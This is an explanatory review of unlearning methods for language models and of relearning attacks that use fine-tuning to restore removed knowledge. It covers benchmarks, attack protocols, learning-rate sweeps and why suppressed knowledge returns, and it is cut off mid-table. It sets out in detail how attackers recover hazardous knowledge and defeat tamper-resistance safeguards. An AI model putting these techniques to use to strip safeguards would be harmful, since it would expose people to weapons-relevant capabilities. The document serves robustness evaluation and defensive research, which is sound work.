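# Which unlearning methods resist relearning, and how long they hold

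## What unlearning and relearning are

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trace the field's early growth to privacy regulation, and most early methods erased particular records or facts. Large language models brought other uses. Authors and publishers want their copyrighted text removed from models, and some developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

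The sure way to make a model unlearn something is to remove the unwanted text from the training data and retrain from scratch. Doing this for every request costs too much for a large model, so researchers have devised cheaper methods that alter the finished model. With many of these methods, a little further training brings the lost knowledge back. Training an unlearned model to recover that knowledge is called a relearning attack.

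### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when the model acquires most of its knowledge. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as the sample dialogues that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

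Both stages consist of training steps. In each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model, computes the loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of that shift. A rate that is too low makes learning very slow, and one that is too high ruins the model's performance.

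Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added beside them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at a typical rank of 16 adjusts about 131,000. LoRA therefore needs much less memory, which matters to an attacker with one rented graphics card.

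### The forget set, the retain set and the attack

An unlearning method usually works from two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measure how well the resulting model performs on the retained abilities, and how well it performs on the forget topic after somebody has tried to draw the knowledge out. Testing after such an attempt distinguishes robust unlearning from ordinary unlearning.

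Researchers use the relearning attack to draw out any knowledge that remains after unlearning, because earlier work repeatedly found it among the most effective attacks. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set, or on other text that helps revive the topic, and then tests the model again.

Anyone who holds the weights can do this. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can also switch off any filter that came with the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. The paper also notes that harmless-looking fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour, so safeguards may fail even when nobody intends it.

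Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a programming interface (API), so a customer can attack a model without having access to its weights. The company can counter this by applying unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and just before it serves the model, which is why Li and colleagues left relearning outside their main threat model. This works only if the company runs the unlearning again each time, and it doesn't help with weights that someone else already has.

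### Suppression and removal

When a model fails every question about a topic, the knowledge may have been suppressed, meaning it is hidden but still in the weights, or removed, meaning nothing is left in the weights that would speed relearning. The two can look the same from the outside before an attack.

In their distillation paper, Lee and colleagues trained a model that had learned the forget topic until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model never trained on that topic. When both were fine-tuned on the topic, the first model still learned it much faster than the second. No test of ordinary answers could have distinguished the two models, so claims of removal need to be tested with an attack.

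The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts a grade between the two, for methods that weaken the model's internal representation of a topic without erasing it. Its top grade, true forgetting, requires the model to be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. None of the three families of gradient-based methods in the survey reaches it.

A model can still learn a subject after its knowledge of that subject has been removed in this sense. With no trace of virology in its weights, it can learn virology from a textbook, as any untrained model of the same design can, but it has no head start. Measuring a head start requires a comparison, and two models serve as reference points.

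The *original model* (also called the reference model) is the model before unlearning. It shows how much knowledge there was to lose, and what an attacker could have used without any relearning if the developer had not unlearned it. The *filtered model* (also called the oracle model) is trained from scratch on the same data minus everything about the forget topic. It is the usual standard because it has the general abilities of the original but never learned the topic, so training it on the topic shows how much effort it takes to teach the topic from zero. An unlearned model that relearns as slowly as the filtered model learns shows no sign of leftover knowledge, while one that relearns ten times faster has kept some.

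The standard is hard to apply in practice. It requires a perfect filter, but real filters miss documents. Casper and colleagues also list as an open question whether a model can piece together an unsafe capability from harmless text that passes the filter. Training a filtered twin takes a second pretraining run, so researchers mostly do it for small models. Most published models have no filtered twin, so claims of removal rely on a substitute for it.

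### Records and capabilities

Deleting particular records for privacy is a different task from removing a capability, although the same methods are often used for both. In the privacy case, the forget set is itself part of the training data, such as one patient's file, and the ideal result behaves exactly like a model retrained on everything else. A model can therefore forget too strongly. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the unlearned model assigns the patient's file an abnormally low probability compared with similar files it has never seen, an observer can infer that the file was in the training data. For a medical model, that inference alone may reveal the diagnosis.

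When unlearning targets a capability, the forget set is a sample that represents a whole topic. Li and colleagues, for example, used biology papers from PubMed and hoped that the effect would spread to related knowledge from other documents. It is acceptable for such a model to look conspicuously ignorant of the topic, as long as the knowledge does not come back. Most of the evidence on relearning dangerous knowledge therefore comes from this second kind of unlearning.

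### The main families of methods

Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set, and GradDiff adds normal training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a bounded form of gradient ascent that treats forget examples as rejected answers and limits how far the model drifts from the original. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes one layer's activations (the intermediate values the model computes) on forget text toward a random direction. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a meta-learning method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still works after them. Distillation into a fresh student trains a new network, from random weights, to reproduce the outputs of a model that has already undergone unlearning. Data filtering removes the topic from the data before pretraining.

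### The tests, and what a score at chance means

Four tests recur in this literature. The usual measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues assembled its 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, matters most for relearning. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of truly dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would defeat the purpose. To check that the public questions were a good proxy, the team also tested Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, on 122 withheld biology questions that experts had flagged as sensitive. The model scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

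Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average. A score of 25% shows only that the model's answers carry no information about which option is right. The usual scoring procedure takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, so a model whose output is garbled also scores near 25%, whatever its weights contain. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model still has some knowledge of the right answers, because it could not otherwise avoid them so reliably.

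A score described as near chance can still be clearly above it. Li and colleagues describe Zephyr-7B as close to random on WMDP-Bio after RMU, which lowered its score from 63.7% to 31.2%. Guessing on the 1,273 questions would give an average score of 25%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so 31.2% is about five standard errors above chance. The difference may come partly from skill at spotting the likely option from its wording and partly from knowledge.

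Researchers usually check for collateral damage with MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered 15,908 questions from 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question again has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. An unlearned model should score about the same as the original, but the average can hide damage in individual subjects. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's overall score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, while its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

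TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests unlearning for privacy. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, the experimenter knows that the model learned about them only from the fine-tuning. The main score compares the probabilities the model gives to false answers and to a rephrased true answer, so it can detect when a model has stopped reciting the true answer but still favors it.

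TOFU's equivalent of the filtered model, which is the right comparison, also takes little compute to produce. It needs only a short fine-tuning run on the authors to be kept, with no second pretraining. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. TOFU is limited as a test of relearning because the model learned these facts in one brief round of fine-tuning, and knowledge built up over a whole pretraining run may be harder to remove.

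MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. Lee, Huang and their co-authors score six things: whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it answers questions about them, whether an observer can tell that it was trained on them, how well it keeps other knowledge, how it performs with larger forget sets, and how it performs after repeated unlearning requests. The first two scores measure how much the model's wording overlaps with the true text, so they have no 25% floor, and the baseline is a retrained model. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns against drawing firm conclusions from MUSE because the benchmark's questions cover only a very small part of the text that the model should forget.

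Neither MUSE's six criteria nor TOFU's scores cover resistance to relearning. All four tests measure a model's current state, so they provide evidence about robustness only when someone runs them before and after attacking the model.

### What the attacker has to pay

Casper and colleagues observe that an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make the job "sufficiently onerous". Robustness is therefore the amount of extra work a method creates for an attacker, and this is what matters when choosing a method or judging a claim about one. Suppose that an unlearned model regains its old WMDP-Bio score after 100 training steps, while a filtered model, which never learned the material, needs 10,000 to reach the same score. The attacker then needs only 1% of the steps that real ignorance would have required. The attacker also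 needs text on the topic, trial runs to find a good learning rate, and money for computing time.

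## Running the relearning attack and reading the result

A relearning attack can fail because the knowledge is gone or because the attacker picked a poor learning rate. The score looks the same either way, so most of the procedure guards against a weak attack.

### The procedure

The tester first decides what data the attacker has. Some attackers have the forget set itself, while one with only the retain set is closer to an ordinary customer who fine-tunes the model on harmless material. Pal (2025) reviewed twelve methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* and found that fine-tuning on the topic and fine-tuning on unrelated text expose quite different weaknesses, so resistance to one is poor evidence of resistance to the other.

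The attacker's data must not contain the answers to the test questions, or the model could learn them during the attack. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, prevent this by using facts, such as the years of unrelated events, where knowing some does not help in guessing the others. They unlearn all the facts, fine-tune the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. If the model recovers the held-out facts, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

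The tester then tries a range of learning rates and more than one optimizer (the rule that turns the loss on each batch into a change of the weights). The most damaging setting differs from one unlearned model to another, so each model needs its own sweep. Deeb and Roger used six learning rates, each double the last. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. Their benchmark tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, a different safeguard from unlearning, but the same kind of search works for both.

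The step limit should be high enough for recovery to level off. *RepSelect* (2026) tunes the learning rate until recovery levels off within 10 epochs (passes through the attacker's data). *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) runs its attack on WMDP questions for 100 epochs. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

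The tester keeps the worst case, the highest forget score at any point in any run, because a real attacker can stop whenever the model is good enough. Taking the maximum of many noisy scores also picks out lucky ones, so the 100-epoch protocol averages accuracy over windows of 10 epochs before taking the maximum. A limit on damage to the model is also useful. Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that make the model lose at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, their most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and few attackers would have a use for it.

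Each setting needs several runs with different seeds, which fix random choices such as the order of the examples. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one learning rate, a model unlearned with GradDiff took 223 steps on average to relearn, with a spread of 248. Those figures fit two runs of about 80 steps and a third that had not relearned by the limit of 510. A single run could have made the model look fragile or robust, depending on the seed.

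Finally, the tester runs the same attack, including the sweep, on the original model and the filtered model. The original model provides a ceiling for recovery, and the filtered model provides a baseline.

### Three measures that can disagree

Let A(t) be the highest accuracy on the forget topic that any run in the sweep has reached by step t. The usual measures all come from this curve:

- steps to threshold = the smallest t for which A(t) ≥ τ, where τ is a score chosen in advance
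- accuracy after a fixed budget = A(B), where B is the number of steps the attacker can afford
- recovery rate = A(B) of the unlearned model ÷ A(B) of the original model

Deeb and Roger use the recovery rate. Guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so when the original model scores 65%, this rate cannot fall much below 38% (25/65).

Suppose that a developer tests two invented methods, P and Q, and gets these accuracies:

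| Steps | Original model | Method P | Method Q | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 50 | 64% | 52% | 30% | 27% |
| 100 | 65% | 54% | 38% | 28% |
| 200 | 65% | 55% | 51% | 30% |
| 500 | 65% | 55% | 64% | 36% |

With a threshold of 50%, Q looks four times as robust as P, because P reaches 50% by step 50 and Q does so at about step 200. After the full 500 steps, P is at 55% and Q at 64%, which are recovery rates of 85% and 98%, so P looks better. P still has most of the knowledge, hidden very shallowly, but seems to have lost some of it, while Q still has nearly all of it, hidden a little deeper. A developer worried about casual tampering would prefer Q, and one who expects a patient attacker would prefer P, though neither comes close to the filtered model. Raising the threshold to 60% would also reverse the first ranking, because P never reaches 60%. The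 whole curve is worth publishing, since a single number at one threshold doesn't show these differences.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) avoids the threshold by adding up, over the whole relearning run, the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss:

relearning convergence delay = ∫ (L(t) − L*) dt

This measure uses every point on the loss curve, so a method that drives the starting loss very high raises the total even if the model then recovers quickly. A large delay therefore does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

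### What the choice of settings does

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, varied one attack along four axes. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on the version of TOFU that asks the model to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. Their score is extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. A score near 0 means that the model cannot complete it, and 1 means that it needs no help. They compared RMU, NPO and their own pruning method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), with a model fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept, TOFU's equivalent of the filtered model. The attacker in this table trains on the forget and retain sets together, with the common optimizer AdamW. (The notation 1e-5 means 0.00001.)

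| Learning rate and length | Retain-only model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 5e-6, 1 epoch | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 1e-5, 1 epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2e-5, 1 epoch | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 5e-5, 1 epoch | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 1e-4, 1 epoch | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| 1e-5, 3 epochs | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
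| 1e-5, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

At a learning rate of 5e-6, the attack recovers almost nothing, and RMU scores best of the three methods. At 1e-5, RMU scores worst by a wide margin. At 1e-4, the attack damages every model so badly that the methods look alike. The attack recovers the most from RMU at 2e-5, and from NPO and FRP at 5e-5. A comparison at any single rate would therefore favour one of the methods.

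Chen and colleagues ran every optimizer at a learning rate of 1e-4. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, recovered nothing from any model, and Adafactor wrecked them all. Adagrad was effective, raising RMU to 0.597 and NPO to 0.208, compared with 0.137 for FRP. Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate. However, 1e-4 is the rate at which AdamW wrecks the models, and optimizers need very different rates, so a larger rate might have made SGD a working attack. The experiment does show that a tester has to tune the rate again for each optimizer.

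The authors conclude that access to the forgotten examples makes an attack strong. One epoch at 1e-5 on the forget and retain sets together brought RMU to 0.461, compared with 0.039 for the retain set alone and 0.037 for paraphrases of the forget set. But the forget set alone also recovered almost nothing, at 0.038. That run lasted only about 50 steps, while the combined set has ten times as many examples, so its run was much longer. The attacker seems to need both the forgotten text and enough steps. A longer run on the forget set alone would have shown how much each contributes.

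Results can also vary between two models from the same method. The retain-only attack left this RMU model at 0.039, but in the paper's main experiment it raised another RMU model of the same size, on the same task, to 0.291. All of these experiments use one seed.

More training undid every method. The order stayed the same at one, two, three, five and ten epochs, with FRP recovering least and RMU most, but by the tenth epoch even FRP had reached 0.752. The model that had never seen the 20 authors reached 0.365 by then, because the attacker was teaching it about them.

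### Relearning or learning anew

The 0.365 figure shows the main confound in any relearning test, which is that fine-tuning can add knowledge to the weights as well as reveal knowledge already there. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises this as the first of two objections to the tests in common use.

Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. The fine-tuning should not have helped, because facts about one invented author don't reveal facts about another. The model's accuracy still rose significantly, presumably because the invented biographies share patterns that a model can pick up. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have concluded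 that the unlearning method had failed to remove the facts.

Their other objection is that results depend on the format. An unlearned model relearned from fewer examples when the attack used the same format as the unlearning, whether questions or running text, so an attacker who guesses the wrong format will find the model more robust than it is. The scoring method also matters. When the team scored the probability of the letters A to D, fine-tuning brought unlearned models back to about the original accuracy on WMDP-Bio. When they scored the probability of each answer's full text, the recovery was much less complete, particularly for NPO, so a test that scores only the letters can understate unlearning.

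Feng and colleagues ask testers to add as little information as possible during the attack and to test models in the ways people will use them. They recommend that each study state an "injection budget", a cap on how much information the attack may add, and report leakage across several formats. They admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure this budget.

The injection argument is most convincing for small artificial benchmarks like TOFU and for attacks that use a lot of text on the topic. It is less convincing for very small attacks, because a handful of examples cannot teach the answers to hundreds of biology questions. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which five examples from outside the forget set raised an RMU model's WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

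The filtered model controls for injection because the same attack teaches it too. The gap between the unlearned model's score and the filtered model's is the evidence for leftover knowledge. In the invented example above, the filtered model reached 36% after 500 steps, so injection doesn't explain 19 points of P's score or 28 points of Q's. Deeb and Roger object to counting steps to threshold for the same reason. Without a baseline, nobody can tell from a result of 200 steps whether the knowledge was hidden or gone.

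Where no filtered model exists, the researchers' split of independent facts is a good substitute. To check it, they ran the attack on a model that had never seen their randomly generated birthdays, and the model scored at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. The split only works for separate facts, because a skill such as programming can't be divided into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

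The comparison with a filtered model can mislead if unlearning has damaged the unlearned model. A damaged model may learn everything slowly, including the forget topic, and so relearn that topic as slowly as the filtered model even though some knowledge remains. The two models should have similar general ability before anyone compares their learning speed.

### How a weak attack produces a false claim

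In the comparison of methods by Rosati and colleagues, an RMU model attacked at a learning rate of 1e-6 was still below the 60% threshold on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At 1e-5, the same model passed 60% in about 30 steps. A developer who tested only at 1e-6 could truthfully write that the model withstood 510 steps of fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues show the same effect with a refusal safeguard called Booster. They tuned Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence setting they tried. They cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers estimate that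 the best defences resist several hundred.

When an attack on a new method fails, it is therefore necessary to check that the attack works at all. The simplest check is to run it on a model whose knowledge is known to be suppressed rather than removed. If that model doesn't recover the knowledge either, the attack was too weak. Chen and colleagues similarly discard any setting in which no method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10. The learning rate sweep also needs checking, because if the most effective rate is the highest one tried, a higher rate might work better. Deeb and Roger had to widen their search to break RepNoise, a defence built to resist fine-tuning. They then recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

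### Predicting robustness without an attack

All these runs take time, so a score that predicts their outcome would be useful. Earlier work proposed the distance between the original and unlearned weights, on the theory that a model moved further is harder to bring back. Chen and colleagues show that this measure can mislead. They added enough random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B to move them nearly as far as FRP does. The model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and then slightly further under attack. The noisy model looks robust when judged by weight distance or by the change in its score during the attack, although it had forgotten very little.

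Their alternative, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), depends on which weights changed. For a weight w whose input has strength f on forget text and r on retain text, they define:

forget importance = |w| × f / r

retain importance = |w| × r / f

They then square the change that unlearning made to each weight and compare the pattern of changes with each pattern of importance. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns line up and 0 when they are unrelated:

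FRAG = cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retain importance, squared change)

Fine-tuning updates a weight in proportion to the strength of its input. If that input is inactive on retain text, training on retain text leaves the weight at the value unlearning gave it. According to the paper, this protection weakens when the attacker also has the forget set, which activates those inputs again.

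Across 30 unlearned models under the combined forget-and-retain attack, FRAG's rank correlation with recovery was −0.78, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The correlation for distance was −0.36. Without the FRP models, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

Most of that success seems to come from separating pruning methods from the others. Two of the five methods tested set selected weights to zero, and their FRAG scores are more than ten times as high as any score for GradDiff, NPO or RMU. Among those three, FRAG does not predict recovery. In all six pairs of RMU and NPO models matched by size and forget set, RMU recovered at least twice as much, yet its FRAG score was higher in five pairs and equal in the sixth. Across all 18 models from the three methods, the published figures give a rank correlation between FRAG and recovery of about +0.1, which is close to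 zero and has the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues concede that FRAG ranks these methods "only coarsely". It takes 25 seconds on a small model, compared with about half an hour for their shortest attack, but a developer cannot use it to choose between NPO and RMU.

FRP turns the same idea into an unlearning method. Within each row of the weight matrices in the model's feed-forward layers, it scores each weight by its forget importance, minus a small penalty for retain importance, plus a bonus for size. It then sets the top-scoring 3% to zero. On the 20-author task, the combined attack raised extraction strength by 0.059 after FRP, compared with 0.300 after NPO and 0.644 after RMU.

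FRP does considerable damage to the abilities a model is meant to retain. A combined score for these abilities was 0.408 after FRP, against 0.593 for the model trained only on the authors to be kept. When Chen and colleagues compared FRP with RMU models of similar retained ability, FRP still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less, so the damage does not explain the whole advantage. On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP lowered the cybersecurity score only to 42.9%, far above chance, and lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. A retain-only attack did not raise the cybersecurity score, but the model still had much of the knowledge before the attack.

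### What a report must state

Two relearning results are comparable only if both reports give the following:

- which unlearned model the tester attacked, and its forget score and general ability before and after the attack
- the attacker's data: its source, amount and format, and any overlap with the test questions
- the learning rates, optimizers and batch sizes tried on each model, and whether the attack used full fine-tuning or LoRA
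- the step limit, and whether recovery had levelled off by then
- the number of seeds and the spread between them
- how the tester scored the answers, which threshold applied, and whether the result is a worst case or an average
- the results of the same attack on the original model and on a filtered model, or on the nearest available substitute

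## Why fine-tuning quickly undoes suppression

Comparing an unlearned model with a filtered model can show that the unlearned model kept some knowledge, but not why a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore it. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that tested unlearning under more favorable conditions than any developer could create.

### The oracle-matching experiment

Many unlearning methods train the original model to answer as if it had never seen the forget set. Normally nobody knows exactly how a model that had never seen it would answer. Lee and colleagues built one, the filtered model (which they call the "oracle"), and used its outputs as the training target.

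They first pretrained two networks of the same design, with 100 million weights each. The original model read 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English and 1 billion of Korean, and the filtered model read only the English. They then trained two students to imitate the filtered model. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other started from random weights. Both read English and Korean text and learned to reproduce the filtered model's probabilities for the next token. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at each position in the text is:

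KL = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, p is the filtered model's probability for that token, and q is the student's. The sum is zero only when p and q are equal for every token. After one pass over the data, the loss was close to zero for both students, so both handled Korean as the English-only model did.

The team then fine-tuned both students and the filtered model on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. This was less than 1% of the Korean used to train the bilingual model. They tried ten learning rates, from 1e-6 to 1e-3, and kept the attacker's best result at each step. At every learning rate, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned Korean much faster than the other two. The student that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the filtered model.

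The arithmetic version used networks with 300 million weights. The original model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mixed with English text. For the filtered model, more English text replaced the multiplication and division. Matching ran for 1,000 steps, as many as the original training, with a higher peak learning rate. The student that started from the original weights still regained multiplication and division quickly, while the other two models relearned them slowly.

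In each version, the two students had the same teacher, data and loss, and differed only in their starting weights, so the head start must have come from those weights. The loss also helps explain why matching the teacher's outputs didn't remove it. Once the outputs agree, the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so training no longer changes anything inside the network that doesn't affect the output.

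Matching outputs therefore does not show removal, even when the match is nearly perfect and covers the forget topic itself. Some change to the weights might still remove knowledge. The student that started from random weights is in effect a bilingual model with every weight overwritten, and it had no head start, so distillation into a new network is a possible remedy. The experiment does not show how much of a network has to change. That depends on what the head start consists of, and researchers have proposed several explanations, which may all be partly true.

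### A short distance in the weights

Unlearning usually changes the weights very little, so a small change from fine-tuning may be enough to undo it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. They trained a network on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes and made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane without having trained on that picture.

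A network retrained without the 500 pictures to be forgotten classified about half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on those pictures to about the same level. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contains none of them, then raised that accuracy to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%.

The methods that failed most completely had moved the weights least, as measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested blends of the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. Blends of the original and retrained networks performed badly, which means a barrier of high loss lay between the two. No such barrier lay between the original network and the most fragile unlearned ones. One of the team's own methods created a barrier without moving the weights far, but it resisted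 relearning less well than the methods that moved them further, so distance was a better predictor of resistance than the presence of a barrier.

The distance that unlearning moves the weights predicts resistance to relearning much less well in language models. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B, selective pruning, which switches off neurons that respond more to forget text than to retain text, moved the weights over 100 times as far as NPO did. The combined forget-and-retain attack still recovered more from the pruned model, raising extraction strength by 0.257, compared with 0.198 for NPO. A large movement can miss the weights that hold the knowledge, as it did when Chen and colleagues added random noise.

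### A sharp region of the loss

Another explanation is that unlearning may leave the model on a narrow peak of forget loss, where small changes to the weights change the loss a great deal. A few steps in almost any direction would then bring the loss down again. This idea motivates the use of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in unlearning to find a broad plateau instead.

Lee and colleagues compared methods after 40 and 500 steps of relearning, and SAM's resistance weakened significantly under the longer attack, so sharpness is not the whole explanation. A plateau seems to delay recovery, but the knowledge is still there for an attacker who trains for longer.

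*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks that encode logical clauses. After one clause was erased, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses brought it back. The paper considered two possible causes: an essentially random change that knocked the weights out of the erased state, or a reversal of the erasure through features that the clauses share. In every scenario, the fraction of the weight change in the direction that would reverse the erasure was close to 1, which favours shared features. Shared features would also explain why harmless data can revive a forgotten topic.

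### Surviving features behind a blocked output

A network's early and middle layers turn text into features, such as what a sentence is about, and its last layers turn those features into probabilities for the next token. Unlearning may leave these features intact and change only how the model uses them.

A small change near the output can make a model appear to lack knowledge it still has. If a model scores the right answer to a four-option question 2 points above each wrong one, the softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives the right answer a probability of 71%. Lowering that one score by 4 points reduces the probability to 4% without changing anything earlier in the network. Fine-tuning only has to raise the score again, whereas in a model that never learned the topic, it would first have to build the relevant features.

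Measurements inside unlearned models fit this account. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared each layer's activations on the same input before and after unlearning, and found that they stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. According to the theory in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, relearning restores the dominant components of a representation fastest.

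*Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German for 8,400 updates, then switched them abruptly to French. These models later relearned German faster than models never trained on German could learn it. Most of this advantage disappeared when the experimenters replaced the earliest layers with those of a model never trained on German. Swapping later layers had less effect.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long such features last. They trained a small network on an artificial grammar in which several expressions stand for the same symbol, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the expressions. The network soon stopped producing the other half, but when one of them appeared in its input, it still treated it as a synonym of those it had kept. It lost this ability only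 after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate, η. Over t steps, a steady push moves a weight by an amount proportional to η × t, while random fluctuations partly cancel out and move it by only about η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under a steady push and 1/η² under noise. Suppression followed the first pattern and the loss of features the second, so at a third of the learning rate, suppression takes about three times as many steps and the loss of features about nine times as many. Luo and colleagues conclude that the training signal turns the behaviour off, and that random drift in the weights later wears the features away.

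Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a network pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the network had stopped writing French. If French returned to the training data before the features had decayed, the network recovered it immediately. After the decay, it relearned French much more slowly, though this may partly reflect general damage from the drift. In larger code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, they saw the two timescales only in some cases.

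Ordinary training can therefore destroy features, but it does so slowly and incidentally. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a full pass over the pretraining data was not enough to destroy the Korean features. The student model kept processing Korean text throughout the matching, which may have kept some of those features in use.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

If features survive suppression, measuring them might show in advance whether forgetting will last. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared the insides of models before unlearning, after it and after relearning. They used four measures:

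- PCA similarity: whether a layer's activations still vary most along the same direction (principal component analysis, or PCA, finds that direction)
- PCA shift: how far a layer's average activation has moved in the plane of its two main directions; the average over all layers is the mean PCA distance
- centered kernel alignment (CKA): how far a layer keeps the same pattern of similarities among inputs, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it
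- Fisher information: how sensitive the loss is to each weight, estimated from squared gradients

Forgetting is *reversible* if brief fine-tuning restores the forget score, and *catastrophic* if unlearning also ruins the abilities the model was meant to retain. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

A single unlearning request almost always produced reversible forgetting. In Yi-6B, PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1 after gradient ascent, and Fisher information shifted only slightly. The small shift gives little support to the sharpness explanation, although Fisher information averages over many gradients and could miss sharpness in the few directions that an attack follows.

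Xu and colleagues then sent the model 100 requests in a row. The table shows the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates, with the forget set as the attacker's data. The original model's forget accuracy was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned | Forget accuracy: relearned | Mean PCA distance: unlearned | Mean PCA distance: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
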